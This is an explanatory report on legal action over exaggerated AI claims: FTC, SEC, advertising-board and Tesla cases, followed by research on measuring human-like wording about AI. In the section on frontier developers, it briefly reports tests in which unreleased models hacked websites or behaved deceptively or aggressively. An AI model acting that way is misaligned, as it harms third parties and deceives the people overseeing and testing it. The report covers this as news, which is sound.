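It has become harder for the FTC to win refunds for consumers. For forty years the agency relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act for most of the money it recovered in fraud cases. The Supreme Court then ruled unanimously, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that this section does not let the agency obtain money for consumers over violations of Section 5. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee, describes the problem and says that Congress could fix it. Until Congress does, a company that exaggerates what its AI product can do for the first time risks little more than an order to stop and whatever payment it agrees to. The FTC can still seek refunds when a company breaks a specific rule, such as the one for sellers of business opportunities, which helps explain why the largest sums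 in its AI cases come from money-making schemes.

A company can also violate Section 5 by giving someone else the tools to deceive, even if it never deals with the deceived customers itself. In May 2026 the FTC used this theory, called "means and instrumentalities" liability, against two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. They had supplied the broadcaster Cox Media Group with sales pitches and answers to customers' questions for an AI advertising service that did not work as described.

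### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for a chatbot-based service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It advertised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC interpreted this advertising as claiming that the software worked like a human lawyer, applying the law to each customer's situation and avoiding pitfalls such as missed filing deadlines. The website also attributed praise to the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

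The FTC's account of the service shows why the message could mislead. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to enter only a short phrase describing it. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but it answered anything the customer typed with the same irrelevant reply about updating their personal details. The service produced a half-page letter with a phrase about the incident, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. DoNotPay relied partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT, but nobody had trained any part of the service on a comprehensive, current body of law. Its employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal documents, and it had hired no lawyers to do so.

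The claim was clearly material, because the product was sold entirely as a cheaper substitute for a lawyer, and someone choosing between the two would want to know whether it worked.

DoNotPay also said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that this claim was false, as were advertisements for features that subscribers could not use at the time. It alleged that the comparison with a human lawyer was false or unsubstantiated. The complaint's central point is that DoNotPay never ran a test in which lawyers and the chatbot drafted the same letter, and it describes no such test by anyone else.

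The test did not require the FTC to show bad faith, but DoNotPay's history makes an honest mistake hard to believe. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which was investigating the company, to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". In June 2023 the company told the Bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. FTC investigators still found it in app stores that November.

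The FTC announced a final order that requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim. The commissioners approved the order 5–0 in January 2025.

That condition leaves room for better software. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who later became the agency's chair, voted for the complaint. His *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) described the case as holding AI companies to the standards of honesty that apply to every industry, not as regulating AI as such. He doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice. The case shows that one product fell short of its advertising in the early 2020s,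 but it is not evidence about how well later models can draft a contract.

### Workado's 98% accurate detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text. From September 2023 it offered unlimited use for $49 a month. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, and said the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

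The figure came from a test on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on academic text. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written pieces was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces.

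This fits the deception test well. Workado made an express numerical claim, and a marketer checking everyday prose would reasonably expect the number to apply to that prose. Accuracy is also the main reason to buy a detector. The FTC did not need to run an experiment, because the developers' published results undercut the advertisement and Workado had not tested the detector on the kind of text its customers would check.

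Workado's claim was far too high, but the FTC then overstated the detector's failure. Its announcement gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint supports that comparison only for spotting AI-written text. If both published figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI pieces, the detector would have recognised about 96% of the human ones. This matters for the students in the complaint's opening example, who were wrongly accused of cheating. Students like them are harmed when a detector flags human writing, and the 53% figure measures how often it catches AI writing.

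Workado paid nothing. The FTC reported that the order, which the commissioners made final in August 2025, requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its AI detectors work, and to email eligible customers about the case. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must also post a description of its evidence within one day of making such a claim, and the order generally lasts 20 years. The 98% advertisements had stopped in June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced its case.

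### The main cases since September 2024

The DoNotPay case was one of five that the FTC announced together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books," said Lina Khan, then the agency's chair. The table lists those five, one of which the agency had filed that June, and the main cases that followed. The third column gives the FTC's allegations. No court has tested most of them, because the companies settled.

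| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" can replace a human one | No testing against a lawyer; some features missing | $193,000; notice to subscribers |
| Rytr | An AI writing tool generates reviews and testimonials | It gave users the means to post false reviews | Ban on selling a review service; set aside in December 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom | AI tools will help online shops earn thousands a month | Customers lost at least $25 million | Court halted the business and appointed a receiver |
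| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Buyers can build an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" | No evidence for promised earnings of $10,000 a month | Court halted the business and appointed a receiver |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from shops using AI pricing tools | Customers lost more than $15.9 million | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended; ban on selling business opportunities |
| Evolv | AI scanners find weapons and ignore harmless objects | Scanners missed weapons and flagged everyday items | Order against unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
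| IntelliVision | Facial recognition free of racial and gender bias | No adequate evidence | Order against unsupported claims |
| accessiBe | An AI tool makes any website meet accessibility standards | The tool did not do so | $1 million |
| Workado | 98% accuracy at detecting AI text | The test behind the figure covered academic text only | No payment; evidence required for future claims |
| Click Profit | AI-assisted online shops bring passive income | Promised earnings seldom appeared | Court halted the business |
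| Growth Cave | AI software does most of the work of an online business | False promises about earnings | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Air AI | Conversational AI will bring buyers substantial income | Unsupported earnings and performance claims; misleading refund guarantees | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; $50,000 paid |
| Cox Media Group, with MindSift and 1010 Digital Works | "Active Listening" targets adverts using overheard conversations | No voice data and no consent; resold email lists | $930,000 in total |

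The Cox case is the clearest example of AI washing. The three firms told small businesses that their algorithm picked out relevant conversations from smart devices in real time, and that the people whose conversations it used had opted in. The FTC alleged that customers instead received email lists that the firms had bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The supposed consent consisted of accepting the terms of service when installing an app. The agency added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voices on that basis would have broken the law. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August, and The Desk (2026) reported that the money is meant to help Cox's customers recover some of what they spent.

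People who never bought the service may also have been misled, because a well-known broadcaster seemed to confirm the popular suspicion that phones listen in. The FTC's case concerned the deceived businesses, and the refunds do nothing to correct the public's impression.

### Product claims, get-rich schemes and the money collected

Six of the thirteen cases concern claims about what an AI product could do: DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado and Cox. Another six mainly concern promises of income, although the FTC also charged one of those companies, Air AI, with making unsupported claims about its product's performance. Rytr fits neither group because the FTC did not accuse it of exaggerating anything.

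In the income cases, sellers often added AI claims to an old kind of fraud. Bratislav Rozenfeld ran his storefront business as Passive Scaling from 2021. After customers who had lost money demanded refunds and sued, he renamed it FBA Machine in 2023 and began advertising "AI-powered" tools for setting prices. The AI label may have made the promise more believable, and the FTC says such firms "seized on the hype surrounding AI", but its announcement does not compare sales before and after the change.

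These proportions are rough. Madison Fleischaker, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, counts more than a dozen AI-washing cases that the FTC began in 2025 alone. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) also notes that many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, so these advertisements are often not aimed at the general public. The Securities and Exchange Commission brings separate cases on behalf of investors.

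The six companies accused of making deceptive claims about their products, together with Cox's two partners, agreed to pay about $2.1 million. Nearly half of that came from accessiBe, while Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado paid nothing. The judgments against the income schemes were much larger, but defendants can end up paying far less than the full amount. Air AI's $50,000 payment is less than 0.3% of its $18 million judgment, and the court suspended part of FBA Machine's judgment because the defendants could not pay it.

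An order may still deter a company, since each repeat of the claim can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, but it does much less to correct beliefs. DoNotPay and Workado had to write to their customers, but someone who saw DoNotPay's advertisement, believed that software could already replace a lawyer and never subscribed would learn of the case only if the press covered it. The sales are some evidence that claims changed what people did. Ascend's customers paid tens of thousands of dollars for a shop and tens of thousands more for stock, but their losses do not show whether the mention of AI persuaded them or the promise of a five-figure monthly income would have been enough.

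### Why the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with an option for generating customer reviews. A subscriber typed in a few generic words and received a detailed review, often with specifics unrelated to the input. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews and others tens of thousands. It charged Rytr with supplying the means to deceive and with an unfair practice likely to fill the marketplace with fake reviews. The order barred the company from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews. The commissioners split 3–2, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting against.

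In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which instructed the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC was also to seek to change or set aside final orders that did. On 22 December 2025 the agency reopened the Rytr case and cancelled the order. By then Ferguson was chair, and none of the three commissioners from the majority was still serving.

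Anthony DiResta, another Holland & Knight lawyer, explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) that the commissioners now held that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. It did not allege that Rytr itself wrote deceptive marketing, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that users would break the law. The commissioners concluded that an order without a violation behind it burdened innovation and brought the public no benefit. They relied on Ferguson's 2024 dissent, which warned that treating a tool as illegal because someone might misuse it "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

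The dissent seems to have the better reading of the law on suppliers. The FTC alleged only that the reviews *potentially* contained false information. It had evidence of how many reviews subscribers generated, and strong reason to infer that many were false, but it left open how many anyone had published. A person with an honest opinion could also have used the tool for a draft and corrected it. The original majority still had a case. A subscriber who produces tens of thousands of reviews can hardly have tried that many products, and software that invents details about a purchase is unlikely to describe it truthfully. The order was also narrow. It let Rytr keep selling its general writing assistant, so the talk of strangling a technology sounds exaggerated.

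The commissioners kept that kind of liability and used it five months later against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, whose sales materials were themselves false. They distinguish suppliers that provide false claims from suppliers whose tools could help someone else make them. The change did not help companies that overstate their own products. The FTC made the Workado order final one month after the Action Plan appeared and brought its case against Cox ten months after the plan.

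### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the deception test to the answers AI systems give. The FTC argues that companies sell these systems as tools designed to give the best output the technology allows, so customers reasonably expect accuracy to be the goal. A company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal would then be deceiving its customers.

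Mistakes alone would not break the law under the proposal. DiResta explains that a company could be liable if it misrepresented how likely its system was to be wrong, or if errors resulted from designing the system to put other aims ahead of what users reasonably expect. The company could protect itself by disclosing those aims prominently, not just in the terms of service.

The clause about misrepresented error rates rests on settled law and would put a chatbot maker that understates its mistakes in much the same position as Workado. The FTC put more emphasis on companies that distort answers for undisclosed "ideological objectives". It singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output, and argued that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict. The previous December, President Trump had ordered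 a statement on state laws of this kind. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the move to the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked that plan, saying it would make the agency "a great national nanny", and Congress cut back the FTC's powers. The parallel is imperfect, because the 1978 plan would have restricted advertisements, while an AI company could satisfy the new statement by disclosing its aims. The concern about an agency reaching beyond its competence is more persuasive.

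Workado had advertised a number, and a published test contradicted it. No such benchmark exists for whether a chatbot slants its answers on a contested political question, so the FTC would have to decide which answer was accurate. Developers also routinely shape their models' behaviour, for instance by training them to refuse dangerous requests, and the agency would need a principled way to tell ordinary design from hidden ideology. In 2024 Ferguson himself urged colleagues to resist "panicked calls" for the FTC to become the country's comprehensive AI regulator. He could reply that the proposal uses the same law as the DoNotPay case. But that law requires a representation, and someone would have to investigate whether customers take a chatbot's marketing as a promise of political neutrality.

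### The frontier developers

None of the thirteen cases concerned a claim by a leading AI developer about what its models can do. DoNotPay's service ran partly on ChatGPT, but the FTC acted against DoNotPay for marketing the service as a lawyer. The table therefore provides no evidence on whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic overstate their models' abilities.

If the FTC brought a case like Workado's against a leading developer over an advertised benchmark score, the developer would normally have the test results. The dispute would probably be about whether success on the benchmark carries over to the work customers want done. A looser statement, such as a forecast of superhuman machines, would be much harder to prove deceptive. The evidence would also go out of date quickly. More than a year passed between the last of Workado's 98% advertisements and the final order, and a leading developer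 may replace its model in that time.

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that lets the government gather evidence before any lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the FTC used these demands, each more than 50 pages long, to ask about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

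The FTC's subpoenas followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the subpoenas came amid growing public concern about the risks of such models. They are separate from the agency's earlier inquiry into companion chatbots.

The request for marketing materials makes the deception test relevant to the inquiry. The FTC could compare what each company told customers about its safeguards with what the company's records showed at the time. If a company had promised more protection than it had reason to expect, it would have overclaimed reliability, and the substantiation rule would apply as it did to Workado. Such a case would not test the companies' claims about their models' intelligence. The FTC's demands are not accusations,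 but on the day it sent them, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

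## Securities, advertising and self-driving cases

In the United States, the FTC protects people who buy a product, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces separate protections for people who invest in the company behind it. A company may not raise money by making an untrue statement of a material fact, or by leaving out a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would have thought it important in deciding whether to invest, whereas the FTC's deception test concerns claims that would affect customers' decisions.

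The two tests can lead to different results for the same product. Suppose a firm sells excellent transcripts and says its software writes them, when typists do the work. A customer who wanted an accurate transcript at the advertised price may have lost nothing. An investor has a serious complaint, because software can handle ten times as many recordings at little extra cost, while the wage bill for typists would rise tenfold.

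Laws also differ in what the accuser must prove about the company's state of mind. The SEC often uses Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires proof only of negligence, but shareholders who sue for fraud usually have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

### Delphia and Global Predictions

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed between 2019 and 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data and could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". It did not have the AI it described. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

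Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that such AI washing "hurts investors", but the announcement includes no estimate of what these clients lost. They may have done no worse than with an honest adviser.

### Human workers sold as automation

Hiding workers and calling their output automated is a form of overclaiming that customers may never notice, since the work still gets done.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through windows. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who had to type in every order. The system then converted a confirmation back into speech. Yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the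 product eliminated human order taking.

Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The rates counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff, so an order still counted as "non-intervention" if a worker abroad had typed it in. Some executives saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that the company was quoting the figure to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That August, Presto was still saying that its system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*.

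After learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed in filings from October to December 2023 that it relied on people. A newer version being tested at a few restaurants still needed a worker for about 70% of orders. Even by Presto's own definition of non-intervention, the average rate was 85%.

The SEC had unusually direct evidence of what one reader of these false claims believed. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had taken the rates to mean that no humans were involved, and learned otherwise only from the company's November 2023 filing. The analyst would have considered the information material in rating the stock. This is evidence about only one person, but that person's job was to understand the company. Presto had received about $50 million from a share sale when it went public in September 2022, and it raised another $9.5 million the following May. The SEC ordered Presto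 not to break the law again but, taking its poor finances into account, imposed no fine. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The allegations against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate in 2018, are more serious. Nate promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. Saniger told investors that the app worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were entering the purchases by hand.

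Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the rate and told employees the figure was a trade secret. He also allegedly had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the service would seem seamless, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. If so, investors who tried the app before buying a stake saw a staged demonstration.

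Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so Saniger may have expected the software to eventually match his claims. Nisli (2026), in a law journal blog post on start-up fundraising, argues that a founder's optimism becomes fraud when the AI label is fabricated. A founder can hope to reach 95% automation within a year without claiming to have already reached it.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first of its kind to head for trial rather than settle. As of June 2026, the next conference in the criminal case was scheduled for 5 November. A trial would test the government's theory against a defence, which the settled cases have not done.

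Using human workers behind an AI service is not fraud if the company discloses it, as Google did with Duplex. A new service may need them to correct errors and produce training data. Investors need to know how many workers are involved, and customers cannot tell that from receiving a correct order.

### The 2026 cases and the investor lawsuits

Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC is applying old law to a new sector. The SEC fined the truck maker Nikola $125 million in 2021, partly over a video in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. The advertising company Kubient told investors that its AI product prevented about 300% more fraud than competitors' products, a figure not based on actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

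Two of the main 2026 cases involving AI companies concern claims about their finances and customers, so neither is evidence that a company exaggerated what its software could do. In April federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven business software, with inventing "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) notes that the alleged lies were about the company's financial condition. In August the SEC (2026) settled with GenesisAI and its founder over statements about projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, who may have been drawn by the promise of AI.

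Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, nearly double the rate of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). These were 13% of the main group of filings but accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in alleged losses. These loss figures measure how far the companies' market value fell at the end of the period each lawsuit covers, not how much false claims cost investors. A share price can also drop because of poor sales, and some of the complaints are mostly about ordinary business trouble.

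### The National Advertising Division and its three recurring faults

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division in 1971 to review national advertisements, on its own initiative or when someone challenges them. It applies the same substantiation rule as the FTC. Its decisions are not legally binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them. Fleischaker lists three faults the division keeps finding in AI advertising: companies advertise features they have not yet released, stage demonstrations the product cannot consistently match, and support productivity claims with users' impressions.

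Apple's marketing of Apple Intelligence is the best-documented example of advertising AI features before they are available. Apple announced this set of features in June 2024 and started selling the iPhone 16 that September. Its website advertised the features as "Available Now", but none was ready when the phone went on sale. The first arrived on 28 October. Image generation and access to ChatGPT followed on 11 December, and a feature that ranks notifications by importance on 31 March 2025. An improved version of the voice assistant Siri, which was supposed to understand what was on the screen and take actions across apps, had still not arrived when the National Advertising Division closed its case that April.

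Apple replied that it had told customers about the staggered release. According to the National Advertising Division's *Apple Inc. (Apple Intelligence)* (2025), the disclosures were in small print at the bottom of the page, reached through a footnote, and in press releases and support pages elsewhere on the site that the claims did not link to. The division found the availability claims unsupported when Apple first made them, and held that a disclosure cannot contradict the main message. It accepted a revised page that said in bold under each Siri feature that the feature was still in development. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but followed the recommendations. Apple also withdrew a commercial called "More Personal Siri", so the division did not rule on whether its demonstration was misleading.

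When nobody has surveyed consumers, the division's staff judge for themselves what message an advertisement conveys. Its decision on Apple is therefore good evidence about the page and the release dates, but not about how many buyers misunderstood.

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action by iPhone owners who said it had promoted Siri abilities that "did not exist at the time", as CTV News' *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims* reported. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. The Next Web put the payment at $25 to $95 for each device, with about 36 million owners eligible. At $25 each, the fund would cover at most 10 million devices, so it can pay that minimum only if most owners do not claim. The settlement does not show how many people bought the phone because of Siri.

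Apple's shareholders have a harder case over the same Siri features because their fraud claim depends on what Apple knew, while a buyer who paid for a missing feature can complain regardless. Apple has asked a judge to dismiss the shareholders' suit, arguing that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac.

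Microsoft's advertising for its Copilot assistant is an example of the third fault. It claimed that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. In its *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025), BBB National Programs, which runs the division, explains that the study showed perceived productivity and was a poor basis for an objective claim. Someone may feel faster because the software has removed the dullest part of a task, even if checking its work takes up the time saved. To measure productivity, Microsoft would have needed to time the work or count the output. The division also found that some of Microsoft's claims about Copilot's abilities were well supported, and it did not find that Copilot fails to save time.

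### Tesla's self-driving claims

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving can also steer through city streets and obey traffic lights. Tesla's instructions for both told drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over.

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed to drive themselves, and published a film of a Model X travelling from a house to the company's offices. The film opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself."

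More than six years later, Reuters reported how Tesla had made the film, citing sworn testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Autopilot software. He testified in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Model X had hit a highway barrier in 2018. Elluswamy said the car in the film had followed a route Tesla mapped in three dimensions beforehand. He also said that drivers had taken control during practice runs and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. According to him, the film was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016.

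Bloomberg then reported on internal emails in which Elon Musk asked for an impressive demonstration and accepted that engineers could write code specially for parts of the drive. Musk wrote that he would present the film as what the car would be able to do in future. That intention counts in his favour, but the on-screen text was in the present tense. Tesla settled with Huang's family in 2024, just before the trial, so no jury considered the film in that case.

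Tesla had to replace the computer in many cars whose owners had paid for Full Self-Driving, and in January 2025 Musk acknowledged that the newer computer would need replacing too. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed Californian buyers to sue as a group over Tesla's claim about its cars' self-driving hardware.

### California's licensing case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in July 2022. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to descriptions of cars making trips without any action by the driver. Tesla answered that its website and manuals clearly told drivers to supervise the car, that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the constitution protected its speech.

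An administrative judge sided with the DMV and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension. Tesla complained that no customer had reported a problem. In February 2026 the DMV announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and that it would not suspend Tesla's licences. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving.

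Tesla's complaint about the missing customers has some merit, because a judge can find a name misleading without measuring anyone's beliefs. But there was evidence outside the case. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on the names of five driver-assistance systems. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured reactions to a name, and owners who have read the car's warnings may know better.

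### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

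McGee testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake. That belief about its reliability had a fatal result, and Tesla's warnings were meant to prevent just such a lapse of attention. Tesla argued that he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's control of his speed, and that no car of that time would have avoided the crash. Tesla had won two earlier trials over Autopilot in California. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the Miami verdict.

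The jury decided whether Autopilot was defectively designed and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. It heard about Musk's public statements but did not decide how much they had influenced McGee, so the $243 million was not an award for false advertising.

Outside the United States, the French consumer-protection authority ordered Tesla in June 2025 to stop deceptive commercial practices, including claims about its cars' ability to drive themselves. It gave the company four months to comply, after which it could impose a penalty of 50,000 euros a day. Apple has faced a proposed class action over Siri in Canada as well, according to heise online's *After report by consumer advocates*.

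Tesla's software improved a great deal while these cases went on. In June 2025 the company began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, though at first an employee rode in the front passenger seat. But buyers who paid for the feature in 2016 had waited years for something the film showed as already working.

### What lawsuits uncover and which claims escape them

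Investigators and opposing lawyers can demand records that a company would not publish, and can question its staff under oath. Viewers of the 2016 film could not have known about the mapped route or the fence. In Presto's case, internal messages showed what executives knew at the time, which outside tests of the product could not have revealed. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, but a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer.

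These records have their own distortions. Plaintiffs pick the most damaging emails, an indictment gives only the prosecutors' side, and most defendants settle without admitting anything. Elluswamy's testimony is more persuasive than most because he was a senior employee and what he said was awkward for his employer.

The cases also over-represent claims that are easy to disprove and that cost someone a lot of money. Investigators could check Presto's stated percentage against a log and Apple's "Available Now" against a release date. Forecasts are much safer for the company. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders over its self-driving statements, partly because some of them concerned future plans. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings also have little reason to sue unless the losses are large and the defendant can pay. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor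 measure of how common overclaiming is, and a rise in filings may reflect falling share prices.

Courts are least useful against the vaguest claims. A company that gives its chatbot a first name and a sympathetic manner may lead customers to believe a lot about it without making any statement a judge could find false.

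## Measuring human-like language in talk about AI

Researchers can count human-like wording about AI in papers, news reports and company posts, but they must first agree on which wording is human-like, and that has proved harder than counting it.

### Which wording counts as human-like

Hou and colleagues edited published articles into matched passages, checking each phrase for two kinds of human-like framing. The first is a verb that mainly describes what people do, such as "craft" or "think". The second is presenting the AI as acting by itself when the sentence could present it as a tool that someone uses. "AI is crafting content" has both. "AI is producing content" has a neutral verb, but the AI still acts alone. "AI is being used to craft content" implies a user but keeps the human verb. Hou and colleagues treated only "AI is being used to produce content" as free of human-like framing.

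Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI* that Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender sorted the wording of scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts into eight categories. Some cover phrases that attribute thinking, products of thinking such as skills, or emotions to a system. Others cover phrases that present it as communicating, helping on its own initiative, or filling a human role such as tutor. The rest are names and personal pronouns, and biological metaphors such as a model "consuming" data. Inie and her co-authors propose plainer replacements for many of these phrases.

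| Human-like wording | Plainer wording | Source of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The model thinks about the problem | The model processes the problem | Hou and colleagues |
| The model performs a task | The model is used to perform a task | Hou and colleagues |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Inie and co-authors |
| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias | Inie and co-authors |
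| The model consumes data | Data is used in setting model weights | Inie and co-authors |

Such edits can change content as well as style. In one of Hou and colleagues' passages, recommendation systems are "smart engines" that strongly influence what people buy. In the plain version, companies use the systems to influence what people buy, so readers learn who is doing the influencing.

Which phrases count as human-like also depends on convention. Hou and colleagues had a language model count human-like phrases in short texts that their participants wrote. They instructed it to flag "AI creates content" but not "the model generates tokens" (tokens are the chunks of text a model handles), although both sentences have an AI as the subject of an active verb.

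Chatbots produce human-like wording too, as when ChatGPT calls itself "I". DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) classified this wording in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, and other researchers have since adapted their categories to what people write about AI. Counts of human-like wording in papers and news leave out what chatbots write, although a daily chatbot user may well read more of it than of any journalist's writing.

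### How AnthroScore works

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, avoided drawing up a list of human-like words. They relied on the fact that English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Their program works in five steps:

1. It finds each sentence that mentions the chosen AI system and replaces the mention with a gap.
2. It passes the sentence to RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps, and records how probable each pronoun is in that position.
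3. It adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns ("he", "she", "her", "him") and, separately, those of the non-human ones ("it", "its").
4. It calculates the sentence's score, *A* = ln(*P*<sub>human</sub> / *P*<sub>non-human</sub>), where ln is the natural logarithm.
5. It averages the scores of all the sentences.

A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. A score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one, and a score of −1 means the reverse.

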